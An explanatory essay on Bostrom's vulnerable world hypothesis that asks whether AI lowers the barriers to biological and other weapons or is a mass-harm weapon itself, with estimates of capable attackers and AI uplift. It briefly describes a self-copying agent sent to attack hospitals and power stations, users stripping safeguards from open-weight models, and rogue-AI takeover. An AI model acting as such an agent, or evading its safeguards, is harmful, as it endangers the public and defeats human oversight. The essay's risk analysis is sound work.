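# Does AI make other weapons easier to use, or is it an easily used weapon itself?

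## What is a black ball, and when is destruction "easy"?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that at least one technology yet to be invented will wreck civilization unless governments first become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, circulated it as a working paper in 2018 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* as *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Many earlier writers had the same worry, but the scientist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knows of no earlier in-depth treatment.

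Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. People can take a ball out but cannot put it back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey (mixed blessings or moderate harms). A black ball is "a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise technology policy.

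Bostrom grants that the urn is a crude model of how technology develops, but he defines a black ball fairly carefully. His "technology" includes scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organizing people, as well as machines. To count as a black ball, a technology has to destroy its own inventors. The European inventions that made ocean travel and conquest possible were arguably a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but they don't meet the definition because those peoples had not invented them.

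### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed hopes of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Nielsen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb, at more than $20 billion in 2023 money.

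Nobody could have known beforehand that a nuclear bomb would be so expensive to build. The obstacle was getting the fissile material. Nielsen points out that the energy itself is cheap, since buying the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion as electricity would cost about $50,000 at wholesale prices.

Bostrom changes that one fact and supposes Szilard had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, would set off a nuclear explosion. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Before long, any inventive science student could work it out. The US government might try to ban nuclear physics, but many unemployed physicists would then try to guess the reason for the ban, and some would guess right. Foreign laboratories would make the discovery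 anyway.

Controlling the materials doesn't work either. A government could ban glass production and seize batteries, but shards of glass would remain for a long time, and a civilization can't do without metal. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy many cities. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live with constant police raids and on-the-spot executions for anyone who keeps the wrong materials. In the pessimistic scenario, society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and people still know how to make the weapons if civilization ever recovers.

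In the real world, only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and no non-state group is known to have had one. He gives part of the credit to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. Those efforts could focus on controlling a rare material that takes large factories to produce. They would have had no such material to control if nuclear weapons could be made from glass and batteries.

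### The hypothesis itself

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if people keep developing technology, they will sooner or later gain abilities that all but guarantee "the devastation of civilization", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines both phrases.

The semi-anarchic default condition is more or less the world as it is now. It has three features:

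1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. (Every functioning state tries to prevent murder, and murders still happen.)
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where they see vital security interests at stake.
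3. *Diverse motivations.* There are a great many actors, with a recognizably human spread of motives. Many of them mostly pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

"By default", in the definition of a black ball, refers to this condition, so whether a ball is black depends on both the technology and the world that draws it. A world that could stop every would-be bomber could survive glass-and-battery bombs. Bostrom can therefore say that the hypothesis, even if true, does not mean civilization is doomed. He lists four ways out: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. The other two carry obvious dangers, which he acknowledges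 but mostly leaves for others to weigh.

Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years. The attacks of 11 September 2001 fall far below both thresholds.

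It is still a much lower bar than extinction. A ball can count as black even though more than four people in five survive it, which sits a little oddly with the word "destroys". Bostrom chose the level on purpose. He wanted to know when the outcome would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or something like world government, and for that, he argues, a catastrophe well short of extinction is enough. (He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that requires an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.)

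Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the rough opposite the Friendly World Hypothesis, the idea that capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to turn up, even if the world stays semi-anarchic.

The fact that nobody has found a black ball so far is only weak evidence for the friendly view, as an example from Nielsen shows. Imagine a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain covered in a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers flames, so the inhabitants have practically never seen fire and would find the idea far-fetched. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could ignite the sand with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Magnesium burns hot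 enough to break more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide, so the fire would feed itself and spread across the desert. The planet is a vulnerable world, but its inhabitants have no reason to suspect it. The example isn't evidence that Earth has an equivalent, but it shows that a long history without such a disaster can't rule one out.

### How easy is too easy?

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, and easy nukes are the model for Type-1. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilization with it. A convenient name for such a technology is "easy-destruction technology".

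The more damage a single use does, the harder a technology can be to use and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone could build a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which would clearly qualify. In another, which he calls "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotonnes. He thinks this might fall just short. Terrorist organizations with money would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive.

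Bostrom then keeps the five people and the year of work, but replaces the bomb with a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. He calls this "moderately easy bio-doom", and it crosses the threshold. Only one group has to succeed once, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last no more than a few years. He has some reason to expect that groups would try, because both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

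A crude estimate of the expected damage from a technology is $N \times p \times D$, where $N$ is the number of people (or small teams) able to use it, $p$ is the fraction of them who would, and $D$ is the damage from each use. This assumes that each of those who would use it succeeds once. In bio-doom, $D$ alone exceeds the threshold, so a single attacker is enough. With city-destroying bombs, $D$ is much smaller. If each bomb killed four million people, it would take 300 of them to reach 1.2 billion deaths, though the world economy might well collapse sooner.

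In the easy nukes scenario, the attackers who destroy three hundred cities don't need to work together or even know of each other. Each destroys one city for private reasons. A conspiracy to destroy that many cities would be hard to pull off, and Bostrom agrees that one person who set out to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities would probably struggle too, even if each bomb were fairly easy to make.

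The law of large numbers makes this plausible. Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million may belong to an "apocalyptic residual" that no threat of punishment would deter. If the rate is exactly one in a million, and a thousand people picked at random can build the weapon, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.1%. If a million can, the chance is 63%. If everyone on Earth can, there are about eight thousand attackers. People with dangerous skills are not a random sample, and Bostrom notes that screening those who work with a technology could make a real difference while it still needs specialist training and equipment. Screening no longer offers that protection once ordinary people can use the technology.

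### Who would do it?

The weakest number in that calculation is $p$, because one in a million is Bostrom's guess and he offers no survey or count to back it. He argues only that human characters and circumstances vary so much that for any action, however self-defeating, some fraction of people would take it. His list of motives for blowing up a city includes ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity.

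Some of those motives don't apply to bio-doom. An extortionist who destroys one city can hope to be paid for sparing the next, but gains nothing from a plague that kills billions and may well kill the extortionist too. So $p$ should shrink as $D$ grows, and for the most destructive technologies it depends on whether anyone wants everyone dead.

A few people have apparently wanted to destroy humanity. *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, discusses people who see human beings as a plague on the natural world, and gives the example of RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that sought to destroy humanity. It also counts Aum Shinrikyo among the groups with apocalyptic ambitions. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adds a philosophical candidate, the negative utilitarian, who holds that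 morality is about minimizing total suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to recommend killing everyone, since the dead don't suffer. These cases establish that the motive exists, but they are very little evidence of how common it is, and having the motive is far from making a competent attempt.

The residual is also not a fixed set of people. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), argues that the useful question is which experiences push someone into it, and suggests that totalitarianism is a major cause. Ye Wenjie is an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the suggestion raises a problem for Bostrom, because heavy surveillance meant to stop the residual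 might enlarge it.

Ćirković hopes that deradicalization could shrink the residual and at least gain time. Bostrom expects less from it, because nobody knows whether a given black ball would require one attacker or ten thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude in between as about equally likely. Halving the residual shrinks it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the range spans three to six orders, that removes about 5 to 10% of the risk.

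### The other three types

Civilization can also come to grief without destruction getting any easier.

In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which neither side could protect its missiles and submarines from a surprise attack, so whoever struck first would be nearly unharmed.

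In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. None of them needs to be malicious, and none could cause the disaster alone.

In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"), a technology has a hidden danger that well-meaning people set off by accident. Before the first nuclear test, physicists at Los Alamos had to calculate whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not. Nine years later, other weapon scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatonnes, but it yielded 15.

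### Some terms from AI

"Artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess programs to systems that write software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the narrower term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that, unlike a chess program, can perform many kinds of task. ChatGPT is a familiar example. Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of text, images or other data instead of writing out the rules it follows. The training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's "weights", which then determine how it responds.

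An AI agent is a general-purpose model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the controls of a computer, so that it can act as well as answer. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans, takes a step, checks the result and continues with little or no human direction. Claude Code, which writes and edits software, is an example.

Many companies keep their models' weights private and let people use the models through an app or internet connection that the company controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. Anyone can then download the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can run the model on their own or rented computers and modify it, including by removing its safeguards.

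## What do the two readings of AI claim, and who holds them?

People who worry that AI could let almost anyone cause mass destruction may mean either of two things. The *threshold-lowering reading* is that AI is dangerous because it makes other destructive technologies easier to obtain or use. If a chatbot coaches a novice through growing a deadly virus, the virus is the weapon, and the AI matters because the novice couldn't have grown it without the chatbot's help. The *weapon reading* is that AI is itself the destructive technology, and that many people can use it. For example, someone could release an AI agent onto the internet with instructions to damage whatever it can reach.

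Either claim could be false. The threshold-lowering reading depends on a *partner technology*, the non-AI technology that does the damage after AI has helped someone use it. That technology has to be capable of enormous harm, and people must be unable to use it today because they lack something AI can supply, such as skill or labour. AI also has to make a real difference, which is usually measured as *uplift*, the gain in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with AI, compared with the same person using other resources such as the internet. The claim fails if uplift is near zero, or if there is an obstacle that advice can't remove. For example, someone with a perfect bomb design still can't build the bomb without enriched uranium. The reading can therefore be true of one partner technology and false of another.

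According to the weapon reading, many users can cause mass harm with AI without combining it with another technology. This is false if the worst that anyone can do with AI alone falls far short of mass harm, or if only a handful of governments can cause such harm with it.

The two readings place AI differently in the rough formula $N \times p \times D$, where $N$ is the number of people able to attack, $p$ is the fraction who would, and $D$ is the damage from each attack. On the threshold-lowering reading, AI mainly raises $N$ for a technology whose $D$ is already large. On the weapon reading, $D$ is damage done by the AI itself.

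Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argue that AI assistants could raise that number, and the risk, by orders of magnitude. If Bostrom is right that about one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, the chance that at least one of 30,000 people would is about 3%, and for three million people it is about 95%. The risk rises only about thirtyfold when the number of people rises a hundredfold, because a probability can't exceed 100%. These results depend on the one-in-a-million guess, but they show why a change in the number of capable people alone could matter so much.

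### Two tests

Two tests help to sort scenarios between the readings. Both apply at the moment when the attacker is ready to begin.

- **The removal test:** take the AI away. Does a weapon remain?
- **The AI-alone test:** leave only the AI, a computer and a network connection. Does the capacity for mass harm remain?

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, supplies a clear case of threshold-lowering. A doomsday cultist asks a very advanced AI to design a virus that spreads as fast as measles, kills like Ebola, passes between people without symptoms like Covid and evades known vaccines. The cultist also wants help making and releasing it. Suppose all this works, and the virus is sitting in a flask. Removing the AI now changes nothing, because the flask is as deadly as before. But a cultist who had only the AI, a computer and a network connection would have an excellent set of instructions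 and no virus. (An agent that ordered the DNA and hired the laboratory staff by itself would be a harder case.)

Suppose someone tells an agent to disable as many hospitals, banks and power stations as possible, and the agent copies itself to other machines and works out how to break into each target as it goes. This is a clear case of AI as the weapon. If every copy disappears, the attack stops and only ordinary computers are left. Taking away everything except the AI, a computer and a network connection doesn't weaken the attack, because the attacker never had anything else. The tests only identify what would be doing the harm, and we would need evidence to tell whether any agent could do harm on a mass scale this way.

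If the AI instead writes a destructive computer program and a person launches it, the AI has helped to build a familiar kind of weapon, because the program still works after the AI is gone.

Which reading is right affects what a government can control. A government that can't keep the cultist from getting advice can still try to keep the cultist from getting DNA, and Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers. If the agent is the weapon, the only things to control are AI and computers, and computers are nearly as common as glass and batteries.

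Neither reading covers an AI that pursues its own goals instead of a person's. Nielsen calls the takeover of the world by such a "rogue" AI the most discussed instance of the vulnerable world hypothesis, but a rogue AI is closer to an enemy or an accident than to a weapon someone uses.

### AI as an aid to other weapons

The idea behind the threshold-lowering reading is older than chatbots. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, set out most of it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine. He observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote,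 and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Joy was thinking of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague in revenge. He was also thinking of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs over 17 years. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

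If knowledge is the last barrier, a machine that provides expert knowledge on request removes it. Joy didn't draw that conclusion. His essay treats intelligent machines as a separate danger, because they might copy themselves and replace humanity. He therefore anticipated the reading that AI makes other weapons easier to use, but didn't quite hold it. His argument also assumes that knowledge is enough, which is much of what people now dispute about biological weapons.

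By 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had put AI in the role of supplier. In a passage that AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* quotes, he wrote that one of the main ways AI could transform the world was by speeding up the development of other, enormously powerful technologies. Terrorists or authoritarians might then get hold of them. (AI Impacts is a research group, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk.)

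Economists have described AI in a similar way without considering weapons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) suggested that AI's largest effect might come from its use as a general-purpose "method of invention", which could change how research itself works. The British innovation foundation Nesta uses the phrase "invention of a method of invention", and considers the breadth of AI's use more interesting than its effect on any one field. Researchers already use machine learning to look for corrosion-resistant metals, better fuel-cell membranes and compounds that absorb pollution.

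In terms of Bostrom's urn, a method of invention lets people draw balls faster but doesn't itself make white ones more likely. The threshold-lowering reading also requires evidence that AI spreads the ability to build weapons to people outside the laboratory. Faster invention alone doesn't show this, because a laboratory could use AI to discover a terrible weapon that only a few specialists could ever build.

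In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) argues that AI is an "enabling technology" rather than a weapon. He sorts technologies by what people design them to do. Missiles and bullets inflict damage, telegraphs and telephones connect people, and railways carry things. Enabling technologies, such as electricity, have no single purpose and become part of many other inventions. Horowitz also compares AI with the internal combustion engine. The same kind of image recognition can label holiday photographs or pick out objects in drone footage for Project Maven, an American military programme.

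This describes the AI that Horowitz was discussing well, but it doesn't settle the question for later systems. He limited his argument to "narrow" AI, meaning programs that do only one task, such as the Go-playing AlphaGo. An agent that can plan and carry out an attack is a different kind of system. A technology's design is also a poor guide to how people can use it. Nobody designed airliners as weapons, but hijackers used them as weapons in September 2001.

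Nielsen's 2025 essay is about artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. Many writers fear that such systems would escape human control. Nielsen thinks the more basic danger is the power they would give to whoever uses them, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and deploy, and capable of ending humanity or killing more than 90% of it. (That is a far higher bar than Bostrom's 15%.)

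Nielsen imagines a sceptic objecting that Nielsen's real worry is scientific ingenuity used for destruction, not superintelligence. Nielsen agrees. Whether recipes for ruin exist is a fact about the universe, he argues, so AI cannot produce one if there are none. If some do exist, AI could find them sooner and greatly reduce the expertise and resources needed to use them.

Nielsen's main historical example is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific training. According to a historian he quotes, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. He considers Aum unusually competent for a group of its kind, and part of his fear is that AI would give other such groups the competence they lack. This is a fair reading, but the episode also shows that a group can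 have a lethal substance and still kill far fewer people than the substance could.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. City AM's *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder's 'civilisational threat' essay?* quotes his claim that AI, without countermeasures, is likely to "continuously lower the barrier to destructive activity" on a growing scale. His main example is biology. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats his description of a "genius in everyone's pocket" who turns every user into a PhD virologist who can follow each step from designing a biological weapon to releasing it.

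Amodei also worries about who would gain the ability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable, and suggesting that the unskilled ones might benefit most from AI. If trained virologists are less likely than other people to want a massacre, giving everyone their skills raises $p$ as well as $N$. Amodei grants that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which weakens the contrast a little, though few of them have studied virology.

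AI Impacts lists several objections to arguments of this kind. An AI that adds general brainpower should speed up the work of preventing disasters too. Many other technologies also accelerate progress, and it isn't clear that AI is worse. And some of the arguments describe an effect but not its size.

Amodei answers the objection about defence, at least for biology, by arguing that a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require very large numbers of people to organize quickly. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to every partner technology. Explosives don't spread by themselves, so AI might help the police about as much as it helps the bomber.

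Later in 2026, Amodei argued for binding regulation and wrote that the best analogy for AI at its current stage was cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. The comparison fits neither reading very well, because it is about defects and carelessness, while both readings are about people who intend harm.

### AI as the weapon

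The most vivid scenario for the other reading comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019). A quadcopter an inch across could carry one or two grams of explosive in a shaped charge, which concentrates the blast in one direction. One gram can pierce nine millimetres of steel, and so presumably a skull. The attackers would give the software thousands of photographs of the kinds of target they want. About three million drones would fit in a large truck, so three trucks could carry nearly ten million to New York. If 5 to 10% found a target, they would kill half a million to a million people. Russell thinks three people could write the program and launch the attack.

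The political scientist Daniel Deudney uses the word "omniviolence" for what such technologies could bring about. Nautilus measures the trend by the ratio of killers to killed, which is about three to a million in Russell's example. Russell himself stresses that the drones save labour, since they need no soldiers, while someone who buys a million guns also needs a million soldiers.

This scenario gives a mixed result on the two tests, although people often treat it as the model of an AI weapon. Removing the AI leaves millions of small flying bombs, but three people could steer only a few of them at a time, so the AI does the work of an army. The AI alone could not do the killing, because it would have no explosives and no drones to carry them. The AI-alone test therefore puts the scenario closer to threshold-lowering than its reputation suggests.

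A defender of the weapon reading could reasonably count the whole armed drone, software included, as the weapon, just as people judge a guided missile together with its guidance system. On that definition, attackers need factories and explosives as well as AI, and the cost of those limits how many people can carry out an attack. Even at $10 each, ten million drones would cost $100 million. At a million deaths per attack, it would also take about 1,200 such attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths.

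Writers who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have something other than the weapon reading in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI is about to become a technology with "destructive potential similar to nuclear weapons". They also say that advanced AI could be a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists, because it would make deadly pathogens easier to design, synthesize and spread. That is the threshold-lowering reading, since on the removal test, taking away the AI would leave the pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues also hold the weapon reading, but they base it on a separate danger in their list, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents.

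Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, because failures in either could be catastrophic and irreversible. The threats he has in mind range from autonomous agents acting against human goals to AI-assisted work on pathogens, so his comparison fits both readings. He also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and to earlier waves of computing, and considers all three comparisons true at once. He adds that AI looks worse than nuclear technology in one respect, because fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once someone has released their weights.

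The plainest statement of the weapon reading is in *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (Hogenhout, 2021), which was written inside the UN's technology office but isn't official UN policy. Hogenhout cites Bostrom for the idea that AI could give "any group that is sufficiently advanced" the power to destroy the world, whatever anyone else does. He says nuclear weapons, biotechnology and perhaps nanotechnology are similar. Just before this, he calls AI "just a tool", and he doesn't explain how a group would use it to destroy the world.

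### AI in Bostrom's own paper

Bostrom's examples of Type-1 vulnerability (easy destruction) are nuclear and biological. He discusses AI mainly in connection with Type-2a vulnerability (dangerous incentives for a few powerful actors).

The clearest passage is in Bostrom's discussion of global governance, where he returns to the "safe first strike" scenario and considers which future technologies might make it real. He names biological weapons and atomically precise manufacturing, then "vast swarms of killer drones, or artificial intelligence, or something else". The next sentence is about the failure of "state actors" to cooperate. Drone swarms, too, appear as a danger from states, and Bostrom has no equivalent of Russell's three men with trucks.

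Note 29 of the paper describes a race to build superintelligence. The leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a competitor who will take greater risks. The harm in this scenario is an accident, not an attack using AI, and Bostrom classes it as Type-2a because competition pushes developers to take the risk.

Two other notes concern states. In note 20, Bostrom lists AI among several advances, including better sensors and drones, that threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals. AI aids another weapon here, but it would make existing bombs more tempting to use first rather than help anyone new build one. In note 48, he imagines rulers with an AI police force and robot workers, who could kill much of their own population without facing a revolt or an economic collapse.

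AI's largest role in the paper is as a defence. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings for signs that someone is preparing an attack. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

So Hogenhout turned a remark about states into a claim about any sufficiently advanced group. This is a legitimate extension of Bostrom's argument, because an AI that was destructive enough and easy enough to use would fit the definition of Type-1. But the extension needs a separate argument, and citing Bostrom isn't a substitute for one.

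Bostrom comes closer to the threshold-lowering reading when he warns against speeding up "enabling technologies" that would directly help people make something terrible, such as DNA synthesis machines. He also proposes a more realistic urn, with elastic bands between some of the balls, so that drawing one drags others along. He doesn't mention AI in either place, though as a general-purpose method of invention it would presumably have many bands attached.

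AI Impacts applies the idea to AI in the hands of small groups. The first premise of its argument is that some technologies could give such groups extreme destructive power without giving anyone else the means of defence. The second is that some people would like to destroy humanity, or would risk doing so for other aims. The third is that advanced AI "may be such a technology, or may produce such technologies".

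The phrase "may be such a technology" expresses the weapon reading. "May produce such technologies" covers both the discovery of new weapons and easier access to them, which AI Impacts lists as separate premises elsewhere on the same page. Joining these possibilities with "or" makes the premise more likely to be true, since any one of them is enough, but also harder to test. If novices with a chatbot grew viruses more successfully than novices without one, that would be evidence of easier access, but almost no evidence about whether an agent could cause mass harm through a network connection.

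## How could one technology make many others easier to misuse?

Few people have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the desire to use one. *Dark Speculation* (2025) credits Holden Karnofsky with the worry that AI could change this by giving would-be attackers the skills they lack. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that a lack of know-how has rarely been the only obstacle to building a weapon. How much AI helps an attacker therefore depends on which obstacles it lowers and how hard the others are to overcome.

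### Six barriers

A destructive project takes knowledge, tacit skill, labour, materials and equipment, money, and enough time to finish before anyone notices.

AI helps most directly with knowledge. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) writes that search engines find documents, while language models can also combine them, explain them to a beginner and mention problems the beginner didn't know to ask about. Even specialists can have such gaps. Seiichi Endo, who led Aum Shinrikyo's biological work, had a PhD in virology, but according to one hypothesis he didn't appreciate the difference between the bacterium that causes botulism and the toxin it makes. When Sandbrink asked ChatGPT in June 2023, it readily explained the difference.

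*Tacit skill* is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera (2026) interviewed experienced laboratory biologists, who learn their trade much as plumbers and surgeons do. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to master the pipette, a tool for moving small, exact amounts of liquid. Sandbrink expects AI to help little with such muscle memory, but thinks it could help more with undocumented tweaks that somebody could put into words, and with know-how that comes from combining several specialisms. Laboratory robots that take instructions in plain language might eventually make muscle memory unnecessary.

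Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for tacit skill provides. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely on it too heavily. The paper cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult lab work, but it applies imperfectly to biology. Olvera notes that a trace of contamination rarely matters in chemistry, but a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture within hours.

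Another barrier is *labour*. AI Impacts observes that large projects have always needed many people, which handicaps any project that most people would refuse to join and some would try to stop. According to Sandbrink, the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret also limited the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes. An AI that did the work of accomplices would weaken this unplanned safeguard.

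AI can't supply *materials and equipment*, but it can advise on what to buy and how to organize the purchases. How much this matters depends on the weapon. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, rates getting the materials for a virus as less difficult than the laboratory work. For a nuclear bomb, getting the materials is the harder part.

Righetti also collects estimates of what past programmes spent. Aum Shinrikyo put about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, into weapons of mass destruction. Iraq spent about $80 million on biological weapons and the Soviet Union about $35 billion. The lone attackers in his study have between $10,000 and $1 million. AI can stretch a small budget by reducing the need to pay experts, but it doesn't make a centrifuge or a fermenter much cheaper.

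The last barrier is *time without detection*. Montague (2023) argues that developing a new and highly dangerous biological agent takes a research programme with a large footprint, and that governments should focus on looking for it. Better advice could shorten the trial and error, leaving less time for anyone to notice. It could also help an attacker plan how to stay hidden.

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two estimates of how many Americans could get past several of these barriers and misuse a virus's genome. Montague started with the 400,000 to 700,000 people who work in biology. He assumed that 10% of them know how to turn an assembled genome into a live virus, that 10% of laboratories have the right equipment, and that 1% of people could work there unsupervised for hundreds of days. That leaves 40 to 70 people. Matt Sharkey of the research organization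 RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone. The two disagreed about how hard it is to produce the live virus and whether anyone would notice a colleague using the laboratory at night.

If AI gave everyone the knowledge that Montague's 10% have, his figure would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700. It would rise no further, because AI would not provide more laboratories or more time to work unsupervised.

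### Floor and ceiling

AI can make a weapon available to more people by lowering the *floor*, the least skill someone needs to cause a given harm. It can also make the worst available weapon worse by raising the *ceiling*, the worst harm that the most skilled people can cause. Sandbrink's main argument is that language models mostly lower the floor, while what he calls biological design tools mostly raise the ceiling.

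A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as the sequences of proteins or genes, and helps to design new ones. RFdiffusion, for example, proposes new proteins. Such a tool is little use to a novice, who can't judge its suggestions or make them in a laboratory, but an expert can use it to attempt things that were previously out of reach. Sandbrink's most serious concern rests on a hypothesis that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts. If evolution imposes this trade-off, a designer might be able to avoid it.

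In 2023 these tools could design only fairly simple proteins with a single function. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours that scientists have since used AI to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The most unusual differed by 7% from anything known in nature, and some outperformed the best natural ones. Bacteriophages are very small and harmless to people, so this is a long way from designing a pandemic, but it shows that a designed virus can outperform its natural relatives. The number of tools is also growing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

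In the formula $N \times p \times D$, a lower floor means more people are able to attack (a larger $N$), and a higher ceiling means each attack does more damage (a larger $D$). A higher ceiling by itself doesn't create an easy-destruction technology, though it could make states more dangerous. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. Sandbrink fears that states would be more tempted to use agents that were more predictable and better targeted.

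Bostrom's Type-1 danger arises when misuse becomes both easier and potentially more harmful. Sandbrink expects language models and design tools to converge. A language model could let people run a design tool by describing what they want, then guide them through making the result. The roles of the two kinds of AI already overlap somewhat. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) judges that ESM3, a protein design tool, could ease four of the seven steps to a biological attack, including building the agent. The paper presents these as subjective judgements about what is plausible.

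### Old threats and new ones

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) drew a related distinction before chatbots worked well. It predicted that AI would both expand existing threats and introduce new ones.

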